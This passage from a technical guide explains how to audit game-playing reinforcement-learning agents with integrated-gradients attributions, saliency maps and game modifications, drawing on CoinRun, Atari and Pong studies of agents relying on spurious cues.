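In the first example, if we raise the first activation to its full value before raising the second, the shares are 2 and 2. In the opposite order, they are 4 and 0. Both pairs sum to 4, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the simplest path and gives equal credit to two variables that play identical roles. They also claimed that no other path gives such variables equal credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer different sets of conditions that only this method satisfies. I would not rely on any of these proofs in an audit, because they show that the method follows from certain rules for sharing credit,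 and someone could reasonably choose other rules.

An alternative called conductance, from *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), keeps the straight path in the image, fading the frame in from a baseline image, and measures how much of the change in output flows through each hidden activation. As *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) explains, this means following the path the activations themselves take, which is usually curved. If the second activation in our example grew as α² while the first grew as 2α, the shares would be about 2.67 and 1.33. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, but notes that recent benchmarks use other versions, including one that scales the activations directly, as Hilton and colleagues did.

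Both methods test the network under conditions it did not meet in training. Scaling the activations may produce combinations that no frame would cause, and fading the frame produces dim images that never occur in the game. If the two methods give very different maps of the same frame, the maps depend on the method as well as the network.

Because the calculation starts from zero, the shares in a map add up to the frame's estimate minus F(0). Hilton and colleagues found F(0) to be of the same order as the value function's average output, so the shares explain only how far the frame's estimate departs from a fairly ordinary one. If F(0) were 90%, for example, the shares in a frame with an estimate of 94% would sum to 4 percentage points.

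Second, an activation of zero always has a share of zero, because the formula multiplies by a_i. The map therefore cannot directly show the effect of an object's absence. If an agent runs forward because no buzzsaw is in sight, and the buzzsaw feature is at zero, that feature's share on the map is zero even though the absence drove the decision.

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at several points on the path. Hilton and colleagues used ten, from α = 0.1 to α = 1. In our example, ten points give shares of 3.1 and 1.1, which sum to 4.2, or 5% too much. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5%. They recommend checking that the shares add up to roughly the right total. This check takes little compute, and anyone presenting an attribution map to an auditor should be able to report the result. But the check only catches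 errors in the arithmetic, since every path has the same total.

### Maps of good and bad news

Adding the shares over all channels gives a map of which positions mattered, and adding them over all positions gives each channel's total contribution. Hilton and colleagues showed both by giving each of their four features (buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and anything moving right) its own colour and drawing its shares over the frame. They drew positive and negative shares on separate pictures, calling a positive share "good news" because it raises the estimated chance of reaching the coin, and a negative share "bad news". A viewer can step through an episode and see the maps alongside the network's outputs and the agent's actions.

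These maps show which feature affected the agent's output and where, while maps made by blurring patches of the screen, as in the Atari studies, show only where. Each position in these maps still represents a window 24 pixels wide, however.

Most of the CoinRun features were close to single channels, so a feature's share was nearly the share of one channel. A feature that mixes channels, with direction d and strength f at some position, contributes f × d to the activations there. Its share is f times the dot product of d and the channels' average gradients. The same calculation works for sparse autoencoder features, provided that the auditor also reports the share of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

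### Explaining the value function or the policy

The formula works for any output of the network, and the choice of output can change the map completely. Hilton and colleagues mostly explained the value function. To explain the policy, we have to start from the logits, the nine scores that the network converts into probabilities for the nine actions.

A single logit is hard to interpret because, as Bloom and Colognese point out in *decision transformer interpretability*, adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If the buzzsaw feature adds 3 to the logits for both jumping and running right, it has no effect on the choice between them, although a map of either logit would show a large contribution. Bloom and Colognese therefore attribute the difference between two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. CoinRun's nine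 actions make 36 pairs, some of which are of no interest because three of the actions do nothing. For an agent suspected of running past the coin, a sensible first pair to compare is right and left.

A map of the value function can be wrong about actions in both directions. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, demonstrate this with two small games. They use Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over every order in which we could reveal the inputs. (In the example above, the two orders gave 2 and 2, and 4 and 0, which average to the 3 and 1 of integrated gradients. The methods disagree on other functions.)

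In one grid game, the best move is always north. With only the agent's position unknown, the expected reward is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces this to 8, whether or not we already know the column, so the row gets a contribution of −0.5. But the agent would go north from either row, so the row has no effect on its choice.

The other game is noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. An agent that plays perfectly always draws, so its value function is zero on every board and every square gets a contribution of zero. On one of those boards, the opponent's two marks in a line force the agent to block the third square, yet both marks contribute zero to the value.

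Something like this could happen in CoinRun, where a well-trained agent finishes more than 99% of levels. If the agent almost always jumps over buzzsaws safely, seeing one may not lower its value estimate much, even though the buzzsaw causes the jump. An object that appears dim in the value map is therefore only weak evidence that the agent is ignoring it.

The policy and the value function can even imply different goals. Langosco and colleagues tested the CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level by making the wall there permeable. The value function's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the policy were aimed at the same place, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. An auditor who relied on the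 value function would have wrongly reported that the agent was heading for the wall.

Explaining the policy avoids that mistake, but it doesn't show whether a feature affects how well the agent does. Beechey and colleagues imagine an agent that turns left at a junction if it sees a road sign and right otherwise, when both routes are equally short. The sign is correctly credited with a large contribution to the decision, but it has no effect on the agent's performance. The sign is still worth reporting in an audit for spurious reliance, because the left turn might be a mistake in another layout, although the policy map can't show whether it would be.

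Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three things to explain about an agent: its behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. A policy map explains behaviour and a value map explains predictions. Neither explains outcomes, because measuring a feature's effect on outcomes requires letting the agent act without that feature.

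### What the CoinRun maps found

Hilton and colleagues used their maps to examine a few of the agent's failures frame by frame, and say they could usually work out what had happened. In the case where a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw, the character drifted too far right in mid-air, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the character to avoid it. In another, the character was standing on a box when the policy chose "down", which cancels a jump but also makes the character step off a box, and there was an enemy below. In a third, the platform the character was about to land on dropped out of view, and the character did not move far enough right to reach it.

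Bad luck in the random draw of actions contributed to some of these failures. Hilton and colleagues chose the examples by hand, so we don't know what fraction of failures the maps can explain. A video of the game would show most of what the researchers describe, but the maps add evidence about which objects the network was responding to at the time.

The two misdetections are a better demonstration of the method, since a video alone would not have revealed them. To find them, Hilton and colleagues searched for steps at which events turned out much better or worse than the value function had estimated. They used a measure called generalized advantage estimation. At each step it starts from the surprise

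δ = reward + 0.999 × (next estimate) − (current estimate)

and adds the surprises at later steps, with weights that shrink by about 5% a step.

One such step was the frame with the false coin, where the estimate jumped from 95% to 98%. If the estimate then fell back to 95%, the surprise on leaving that frame was 0.999 × 0.95 − 0.98, or about −0.03. The map traced the jump to the coin feature's response at the background shape.

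In the other case, the estimate dropped from 94% to 85% for a single frame. The buzzsaw feature responded to the grey-blue character, which was crouching against a mottled background. The frame also contained a real buzzsaw, so someone who knew only that the feature was active might have thought nothing was wrong. The map broke down the feature's effect by position and placed most of it on the character.

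Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour, but both illustrate that the search mainly finds sudden errors. If a background shape made the estimate 3 points too high in every frame of a level, no step in the middle of the level would stand out, because consecutive estimates would agree. An agent that depends on the wrong object may well do so steadily, so an auditor needs other ways to choose which frames to examine.

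### Shares that are hard to interpret

Hilton and colleagues report three peculiarities in their maps, one of which is that attribution is concentrated in very few places. In one frame they show, the ten combinations of position and feature with the largest attributions, out of 4,096, account for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. This fits their suspicion that the network detects objects by small arrangements of pixels. They spread each attribution over neighbouring positions to make its strength easier to judge by eye, so the patches in their display are wider than the underlying responses.

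They also found shares with the wrong sign. In the same frame, the buzzsaw feature has a positive share at one position and a negative share next to it, though a buzzsaw should lower the estimate at both. Their best guess is that this happens because some things tend to occur together in the game. For example, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or it could add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both give the same total whenever the coin and the wall appear together, so training cannot distinguish them.

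In the second network the map would show the wall as bad news, and this would be an accurate account of how that network computes its estimate. The mistake would be to conclude that the network treats walls as dangerous, or that levels with walls go badly. The two networks differ only when the objects come apart:

| What the frame shows | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | +2% | +2% |
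| Coin only | +1% | +3% |
| Wall only | +1% | −1% |

If we moved the coin away from the wall, the estimate would therefore indicate which network we have. An object's share on ordinary levels is also a poor measure of how much the agent's output depends on that object. An auditor should compare the shares of a suspected cue and the intended goal on levels where only one of the two is present.

The third peculiarity of the maps appears in unusual frames. In the frame where the network mistook the character for a buzzsaw, most of the features had large positive and negative shares at once. Hilton and colleagues have no good explanation, though they suggest that the features may interact in more complicated ways than usual. Shares of opposite sign can cancel, so a feature's total may be small even when its shares at individual positions are large. For such a frame, reporting the positive and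 negative totals separately is better than reporting only the net figure.

### Removing a feature and counting the failures

To check their interpretation, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to the feature for buzzsaws and, separately, to the feature for enemies moving left.

If v is the feature's direction, a list of 32 numbers with one per channel, they form the matrix

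P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Applied to any list of 32 activations, P removes the part that lies along v and keeps the rest. If v lies entirely in one channel, P sets that channel to zero and leaves the other 31 alone. The next convolutional layer has filters 5 positions wide and 5 high, and at each of those 25 places there is a 32 by 32 matrix of weights. They multiplied each matrix by P, so that the layer ignores v from then on.

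A pooling step between the two layers works on each channel separately, so removing v after pooling is not quite the same as removing it before if the feature is spread over several channels. The CoinRun features were close enough to single channels that this made little difference, but it could matter in another network.

The edit also removes the feature everywhere on the screen. That would be a problem for the coin feature, which also responds to the character's speed. Removing it would also remove some information about speed, so any change in behaviour could come from losing either the coin information or the speed information.

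Hilton and colleagues ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels each version failed, broken down by what the character hit.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
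| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature raised deaths on buzzsaws from 37 to 1,276 in 10,000 levels, and other kinds of failure did not increase. This is strong evidence that the agent uses the feature to avoid buzzsaws. The edit also shows that the feature affects what the agent does. The maps used to find it could not establish this, because they explain the value function.

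Removing the other feature raised deaths caused by left-moving enemies from 16 to 469, and deaths caused by right-moving enemies from 12 to 97. Hilton and colleagues note that enemies can change direction, so the character may sometimes have failed to avoid a left-moving enemy and hit it after it turned round. The edit may also have removed something the network uses for both kinds of enemy. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

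The last row of the table makes it possible to say how much of the agent's ability to see buzzsaws depends on the feature. When the buzzsaws are invisible, no version of the agent can see them, and the original network dies on them in 32.20% of levels. We can divide the increase caused by the edit by the increase caused by hiding the object, and call the result the edit's coverage:

(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 12.39 / 31.83 ≈ 0.39

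The edit reproduced about 39% of the effect of hiding the buzzsaws. With 10,000 levels in each condition, random variation could shift that figure by only about two percentage points either way. Coverage is the share of the extra deaths that the edit reproduces, not the share of the network's information about buzzsaws that the feature holds. Two detectors might each be enough to prevent most deaths, and then removing either one alone would give low coverage even though removing both would give high coverage.

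Hilton and colleagues tried repeating the procedure to remove more of the buzzsaw signal. They could not get above about 50% without damaging the agent's other abilities, and concluded that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws that their maps had not identified. The network was small, the layer was chosen for its readable features, and buzzsaws had their own clearly labelled detector.

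This result gives auditors reason to be careful with negative findings in particular. If an auditor removes the feature for a suspicious background object and the agent's behaviour does not change, the agent may not depend on the object, or it may detect the object in some other way. Hiding the object in the game itself would help distinguish these cases. If hiding the object changes the behaviour but removing the feature does not, the auditor has removed the wrong feature or only part of what the agent uses to detect the object.

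Hilton and colleagues also did not report a test with invisible enemies, so we can't tell whether the 4.69% death rate after the other edit means that the agent was almost completely blind to enemies moving left or could still see most of them.

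## Testing a saliency claim by changing the game: the Atari studies

The CoinRun maps divide an output among hidden activations, which requires access to the network's internals. Most published heatmaps of game-playing agents instead highlight pixels on the screen, and some need only the agent's inputs and outputs. Researchers have mostly tried them on Atari games, which a person can follow by eye. Several groups have also found ways to alter these games, for example by moving an object or changing a number on the screen. An auditor can use such changes to check whether a map means what it appears to mean.

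### Three ways to score a pixel

Gradient saliency scores each pixel x_i by ∂f/∂x_i, the rate at which the output f changes with that pixel. It is quick to compute, but Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found the maps hard to interpret. They point out that changing an image along the gradient tends to produce one that could not occur in the game.

Their own method blurs a small part of the current frame and measures how far the output moves. For frame I_t and pixel (i, j), the altered frame is

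Φ(I_t, i, j) = I_t ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(I_t, σ_A) ⊙ M(i, j)

Here A(I_t, σ_A) is a copy of the frame blurred all over, with σ_A = 3, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask M(i, j) is highest at the chosen pixel and fades with distance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The altered frame is therefore blurred around (i, j) and almost unchanged elsewhere. The saliency of that place for the policy is

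S_π(t, i, j) = ½‖π_u(I_1:t) − π_u(I′_1:t)‖²

where π_u is the list of logits, I_1:t is the sequence of frames so far, and I′_1:t is the same sequence with the current frame altered. Replacing the logits with the value function gives a second map. The researchers computed a score at every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80 by 80 frame needs 256 altered copies.

The formula squares the changes in the logits and adds them over all the actions, so a bright spot doesn't show which action the region favours. If blurring a region raised all the logits of an agent with six actions by 1, the score would be ½ × 6 = 3, although the probabilities of the actions would stay the same. Blurring also leaves a uniform area unchanged, so these maps, like the CoinRun ones, miss the effect of an object's absence. And since the method blurs only the current frame, an agent with memory may know where the ball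 is from earlier frames and hardly react.

Object saliency measures how much an agent's estimates for its actions change when a whole object is masked. As Atrey, Clary and Jensen describe it in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a program finds objects by matching them to templates, masks each one, and records the change. This gives one number per object, but only for objects that have a template.

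### A cue planted on the screen

Greydanus and colleagues deliberately built agents that played well for the wrong reasons, to test whether their saliency maps could expose them. They took a strong "expert" agent and marked its most probable action in a group of pixels at the top of every frame. Then they trained new agents to predict the expert's actions, which these agents could do from the hint pixels alone. Control agents had the same training but with random values in those pixels, so they had to use the rest of the screen. After three million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as the human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

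The maps distinguished them in all three games. The hint-reading agents' maps highlighted the hint pixels, which is good evidence that blur maps can locate a cue that drives the action. But the planted cue suited the method because it was small, separate from the game, and did not belong there. A bright spot over a ball or an opponent gives a viewer no such reason for suspicion. An auditor who already suspected the hints could also have scrambled them and checked the effect on the score.

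The researchers then asked 31 students which of two agents had the more robust strategy in Breakout, a game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. One agent used the hints and the other was a control. The students answered after watching plain videos and again after watching the same videos with saliency maps.

| Answer | Plain video | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
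| Can't tell | 16.1% (5) | 16.1% (5) |
| Hint-reading agent | 48.4% (15) | 25.8% (8) |
| Control agent | 35.5% (11) | 58.1% (18) |

The maps seem to have helped, but everyone saw them second, so some of the seven extra correct answers may have come from a second look. Even with the maps, only 18 students chose the control agent as the more robust, and 13 did not. After seeing the maps, 21 students said the flawed agent mainly used the hint pixels to make its decisions, so at least three recognized what it depended on but did not judge it less robust.

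### How researchers used the maps

The other agents in that study had no planted cue, so the researchers had to interpret their saliency maps without knowing what the agents relied on. Their best Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. While the agent lined up this shot, the map was bright over its own paddle and dark almost everywhere else, including over the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves and had overfitted to this one opponent. That could be right, but the agent had a memory, so it might have been following the ball from earlier frames. The researchers could have tested which explanation was right by changing how the opponent moved.

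Atrey and colleagues found that such tests were rare. In a pool of 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that rested on saliency maps, all from 11 of the papers. In every claim, the researchers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. The researchers had tested only three of the claims by experiment. For one, they added a pellet next to the usual route of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze. The agent left the pellet uneaten, which supported the suspicion that it had memorised its route. For another, they turned a formation of enemies in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. In the third case, the researchers suspected that an agent steering a submarine had not learned that it needed to surface for oxygen.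 In several more runs, it mostly died of suffocation.

Some of the untested claims were hard to test at all. One held that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could prove that wrong. Atrey and colleagues therefore propose a template:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ agent has learned {representation R} resulting in {behaviour B}

To fill in the template, the researcher must predict a behaviour that might not appear. The researcher then changes the game and checks whether the behaviour appears. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change.

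| Kind of change | Pixels | State of the game | Concept being tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring the layout |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Moving the player somewhere else |

Saliency methods mostly use distortions, such as blurring the ball. The blurred ball stays in the same place, but the game could never display it, so we may not learn much about ordinary play from the network's reaction. A fat-hand change (a term from research on causation) alters more than the researcher intended, which makes it hard to tell what caused the result. Semantics-preserving changes are the most useful for testing a claim. To make them, Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a rewritten set of Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object.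 They trained agents without memory on two games and tested three claims.

### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

Good Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks at one side, so that the ball bounces around behind the wall and scores quickly. Saliency maps tend to be bright over the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that, if so, the brightness should follow the tunnel when it moves. They shifted the whole wall sideways, and the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not return.

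The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was, which counts against the claim that the agent recognises tunnels in general. But the experiment measured only the saliency maps, so it doesn't show whether the agent aims at tunnels. An agent could aim at tunnels on both sides and still be more sensitive to the pixels on one side, particularly if its later layers have separate weights for each part of the screen. We would have to record where the agent sends the ball to find out whether it aims.

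The second claim came from Amidar, in which the player must cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent was using the score to guide its route, since the game is predictable enough for the score to indicate how far along the route the agent is. They changed the displayed number in four ways and recorded the reward and the saliency of the score over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 runs. The table gives the correlation between changes in reward and changes in saliency, both relative to the unaltered game.

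| Change to the displayed score | Object saliency | Blur saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 | −0.09 |

All four changes altered the agent's reward to varying degrees, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original course throughout. Even the largest correlation in the table, 0.274, accounts for less than 8% of the variation (0.274² ≈ 0.075).

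The study describes all but one of the object-saliency correlations as statistically insignificant, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values fit a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent. Because consecutive steps of a game depend on each other, the true uncertainty is larger. The researchers also set saliency to zero after a death and held the reward at its last value, which could by itself make the two differences correlate. The correlations are weak either way, and whether they are exactly zero matters little to an auditor.

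The saliency map correctly marked the score as important, since changing the score harmed play. But the maps didn't show how the agent used the score. They looked much the same whether the number was correct, fixed or counting down. The agent might have used the score to look up its next move or as a rough measure of progress, or the unusual numbers might simply have disrupted the network. We could distinguish these explanations by displaying the score from a different moment of the agent's usual route. If the agent looks up its moves, it should make the move that normally goes with the displayed score. I have not seen anyone report this test.

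In the third case, enemies near the player looked brighter in the saliency maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues first measured the distance and object saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames. The correlation was −0.275 for one enemy, meaning it was brighter when closer, and 0.119 for another, meaning the reverse. For the other three it was close to zero. (The published figure for one of these is −0.298, but its p-value of 0.35 fits −0.0298, so a zero is probably missing.) They then moved the enemies closer and farther away, and the correlations were all between −0.063 and 0.039.

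The blur maps are a better example of why the second step is needed. Without any intervention, all five enemies were brighter when closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32, so observation alone would have seemed to confirm the claim. When the researchers moved the enemies, a weak correlation of −0.126 remained for one enemy, and there was no clear correlation for the others. But judging from the p-values, four of the enemies had only about 110 to 150 measurements each, too few to rule out a correlation of about 0.15. As with the tunnel, the test measured what makes an enemy salient, not whether the agent avoids enemies.

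Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps should be used as exploratory tools, not as explanations. Their evidence covers only three claims, two games and one kind of agent, but it shows that a map can mislead even in simple cases. That is reason enough for an auditor to check a map whenever something depends on it.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) later found a shortcut in Pong that the saliency maps had not revealed. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they built agents whose decision rules people can read. Each agent receives a list of the objects on the screen with their positions, calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses its action with a decision tree. The tree for Pong chose actions based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little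 use of the ball.

This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated. An agent can therefore get into position by copying its opponent. The ball also flickers, so the paddle may have been more reliable to follow.

The decision tree explained only the readable agent. To test whether ordinary agents that play from pixels had the same fault, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The pixel agents' scores fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps of such agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope for a competent player, but did not show that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as a substitute for the ball.

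Hiding the opponent does not make the game too hard. When the researchers removed the opponent from the readable agent's list of objects and retrained it, the new agent could play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent. A better objection is that the pixel agents might have failed only because a Pong screen with one paddle missing was unlike anything they had seen. Hiding the opponent is a distortion in Atrey and colleagues' sense, because it changes the picture but not the game.

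A second version of the game answers this objection by leaving the opponent visible but keeping it still after it has returned the ball. *HackAtari* (2024) explains how to make such versions without the games' source code, by overwriting cells of the console's memory while the game runs. In Pong, two cells hold the position of the opponent's paddle. In this "lazy opponent" version, a program checks the cell with the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, restores the opponent's previous height. Every object looks normal, but the opponent's height no longer indicates where the ball is going. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, summarising the Pong results in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), report that performance dropped here too.

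Delfosse and colleagues call the fault goal misalignment, but it is closer to spurious reliance, because an agent that has lost its cue just fails to return the ball.

### Other games, altered in the same way

Blüml and colleagues extended this kind of test to 17 Atari games, each with one to four altered versions. They chose mostly changes that should make the game easier or leave its difficulty the same, such as stopping all the cars on a road that the player must cross, so that a harder task would not explain an agent's failure. Overall, every type of agent they tested performed worse on the altered versions. Agents trained with a method called IMPALA did best among the pixel agents and stayed above the expert human score on average, but even they lost more than half their performance in 10 of the 15 games chosen for a comparison with people.

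The people in that comparison were not expert players. They practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Their scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in one, and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had a new layout. The researchers measured the change for people and agents alike as

PC = [(M_modif − R_modif) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|

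where M is the player's score and R is the score of random play in the same version. Subtracting R matters because an altered game can hand out points at a different rate. A value of −100% means that the player has become no better than random.

In one version of Amidar the player's character appears as a paint roller, and in another the enemies appear as pigs. The columns give typical scores for agents trained by five methods.

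| Training method | Original | Paint-roller player | Pig enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 867 | 71 | 480 |
| MDQN | 1,481 | 160 | 708 |
| i-DQN | 666 | 529 | 70 |
| PPO | 1,052 | 271 | 1,313 |
| IMPALA | 1,215 | 205 | 1,122 |

The PPO agents lost about three quarters of their score when their own character looked different, but the pigs did not lower it. The i-DQN agents had nearly the opposite weakness. Agents that learn the same game can depend on different parts of the picture, so an auditor can't assume that a result for one agent holds for another.

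Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The Pong test with a lazy opponent supports this well, because the researchers knew which cue the change would break. A drop in performance after a change of appearance is weaker evidence. It shows that the agent depended on how the character looked, but any network might fail to recognise a character drawn in a new way, and a person doing the same task has years of experience with pictures. If the change could happen in use, the distinction between a shortcut and a failure of recognition affects the wording of an audit report more than the decision.

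### Better maps

Researchers have responded to criticism of saliency maps by measuring how well the maps match the network and by designing new maps. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods on agents for four games, using 1,000 frames from each.

They first replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether the maps changed. A map that stays the same cannot depend much on what the network learned. The blur maps changed surprisingly little when the output layer was randomized. Painting the patches black instead of blurring them made hardly any difference. Counting only the change in the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes over all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer, so the weakness came from the adding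 up.

Their second test starts with a completely obscured frame and uncovers it 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the frame), beginning with the pixels the map ranks highest. If the map is right, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. No method was best throughout, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers obscured the frame. In Ms. Pac-Man, a method called SARFA, which focuses on the chosen action, scored 1.70 on a black background, compared with 0.06 for a random map. When random noise covered the frame, SARFA scored −0.74 and the random map −0.22. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps did as well as any of the five methods under noise. SARFA did better in the noise test when the researchers also used noise to make its maps, but those maps did little better than random ones on a black background.

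In the benchmark maps that Huber and colleagues looked at, SARFA never marked the displayed score as relevant, while the other methods regularly did. They suggest that the score is more informative about the value of the situation than about which action to choose. An auditor who sees the score highlighted should therefore make a map for the chosen action before suspecting that the score drives behaviour. In Amidar, though, changing the score did harm play, so the score's absence from such a map would not be enough to rule out its influence.

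Newer methods train a second network to produce the saliency map. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) presents one called VisionMask. The second network learns to produce a mask for each action while the agent's weights stay fixed. It is trained so that the agent still chooses its original action when given only the pixels inside the mask, and favors no action when given only the pixels outside it. A penalty on large masks keeps the network from including the whole screen.

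The table shows how often the agent chose its original action when it saw only what each map marked as important, in the three Atari games Zuo and colleagues used.

| Game | Blur maps | SARFA | Best earlier method | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 27.4% | 27.9% | 90.3% | 98.7% |
| Seaquest | 44.6% | 44.8% | 95.3% | 99.6% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 46.1% | 42.4% | 97.6% | 98.7% |

The gains over blur maps are very large, but those over the best earlier method are only about 1 to 8 percentage points. The comparison also favours VisionMask, because its training rewards keeping the original action, whereas blur maps were not designed as masks. On the uncovering test, measured by area under a curve, VisionMask scored 34.3 in Seaquest, where the next best method scored 30.0, and 62.8 in Ms. Pac-Man, where the next best scored 59.2.

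These scores measure whether the marked pixels are sufficient for the action, not whether the agent is using the right pixels. In ordinary Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle carry nearly the same information. If either were enough to produce the action, the penalty on large masks would favour keeping just one, and a faithful mask could look sensible by marking the ball while the agent still depended on the paddle. Detecting that dependence would require a game in which the ball and the paddle carry different information.

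In some examples, Zuo and colleagues also delete an object that the mask marks. When they removed the shark from a Seaquest frame, the agent stopped firing. They also asked 63 people whether the maps helped them understand the agent's decisions, and over 89% of the responses were positive. They describe no comparison group, however, and people can feel that they understand an agent when they don't. The earlier test with 31 students was smaller but more informative, because its question had a right answer.

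### Testing one salient region

If a saliency map of a Pong agent is bright over the opponent's paddle, the following steps would test whether the agent depends on that paddle. Most of them require no access to the network's hidden layers.

1. **Write the claim down first.** In Atrey and colleagues' template, it might be that the opponent's paddle is salient, that the agent has learned to judge the ball's height from it, and that the agent will therefore line up with the opponent even when the ball is elsewhere. If the agent keeps returning the ball after the two come apart, the claim is wrong.

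2. **Check that the brightness is stable.** Make the map again for the chosen action alone, and with black patches as well as blurred ones. If the paddle is bright in only one version, the map is weak evidence. The claim may still be worth testing if there are other reasons for it.

3. **Hide the region and let the agent play.** This is usually the cheapest test of behaviour. Hide something of similar size elsewhere for comparison, because any strange picture may upset the agent. If hiding the paddle has no effect, the agent may still be able to fall back on another cue.

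4. **Separate the cue from what it stands for.** Keep the opponent visible but stop it from following the ball. Change nothing else, and confirm that the altered game is still playable, either by having people try it or with an agent that never had access to the cue. If an agent has memory, make the change from the start of an episode, since it may otherwise act on what it saw earlier.

5. **Measure what the agent does.** Record the paddle's position and the points won, and don't rely on a second saliency map as the result. With 30 games per version, an observed win rate of 50% is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. With 400 games this falls to about 5.

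6. **Test the most plausible rival explanation.** If the agent copies the opponent, placing the opponent higher or lower should move the agent the same way. If the still opponent merely confuses the agent, its errors should have no such pattern.

7. **Repeat steps 3 to 5 on a region that the map left dark.** Choose one that could plausibly matter, such as the score display. The Atari studies mostly tested bright regions, so they give little idea of how often a dark region turns out to affect the action.

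## The CoinRun coin: an attribution map that did not show the agent's goal

Freezing the opponent's paddle in Pong exposed a dependence that saliency maps had not shown. Researchers made a similar change in CoinRun, where the maps were more detailed and showed the coin raising the agent's estimate of success. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which the character starts at the far left of every level and the coin lies at the far right. The level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. An agent that heads for the coin therefore behaves like one that simply runs right, however many levels the computer generates.

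### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels where the coin was always beside a wall at the right end. They then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still got past the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Agents from several separate training runs did the same.

The training levels varied widely in layout, and Hilton and colleagues associate this kind of variety with readable features. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so nothing in training favoured going to the coin over going to the end. Training can therefore be varied enough for an agent to develop a readable coin feature but still lack the variety the agent needs to learn the intended goal.

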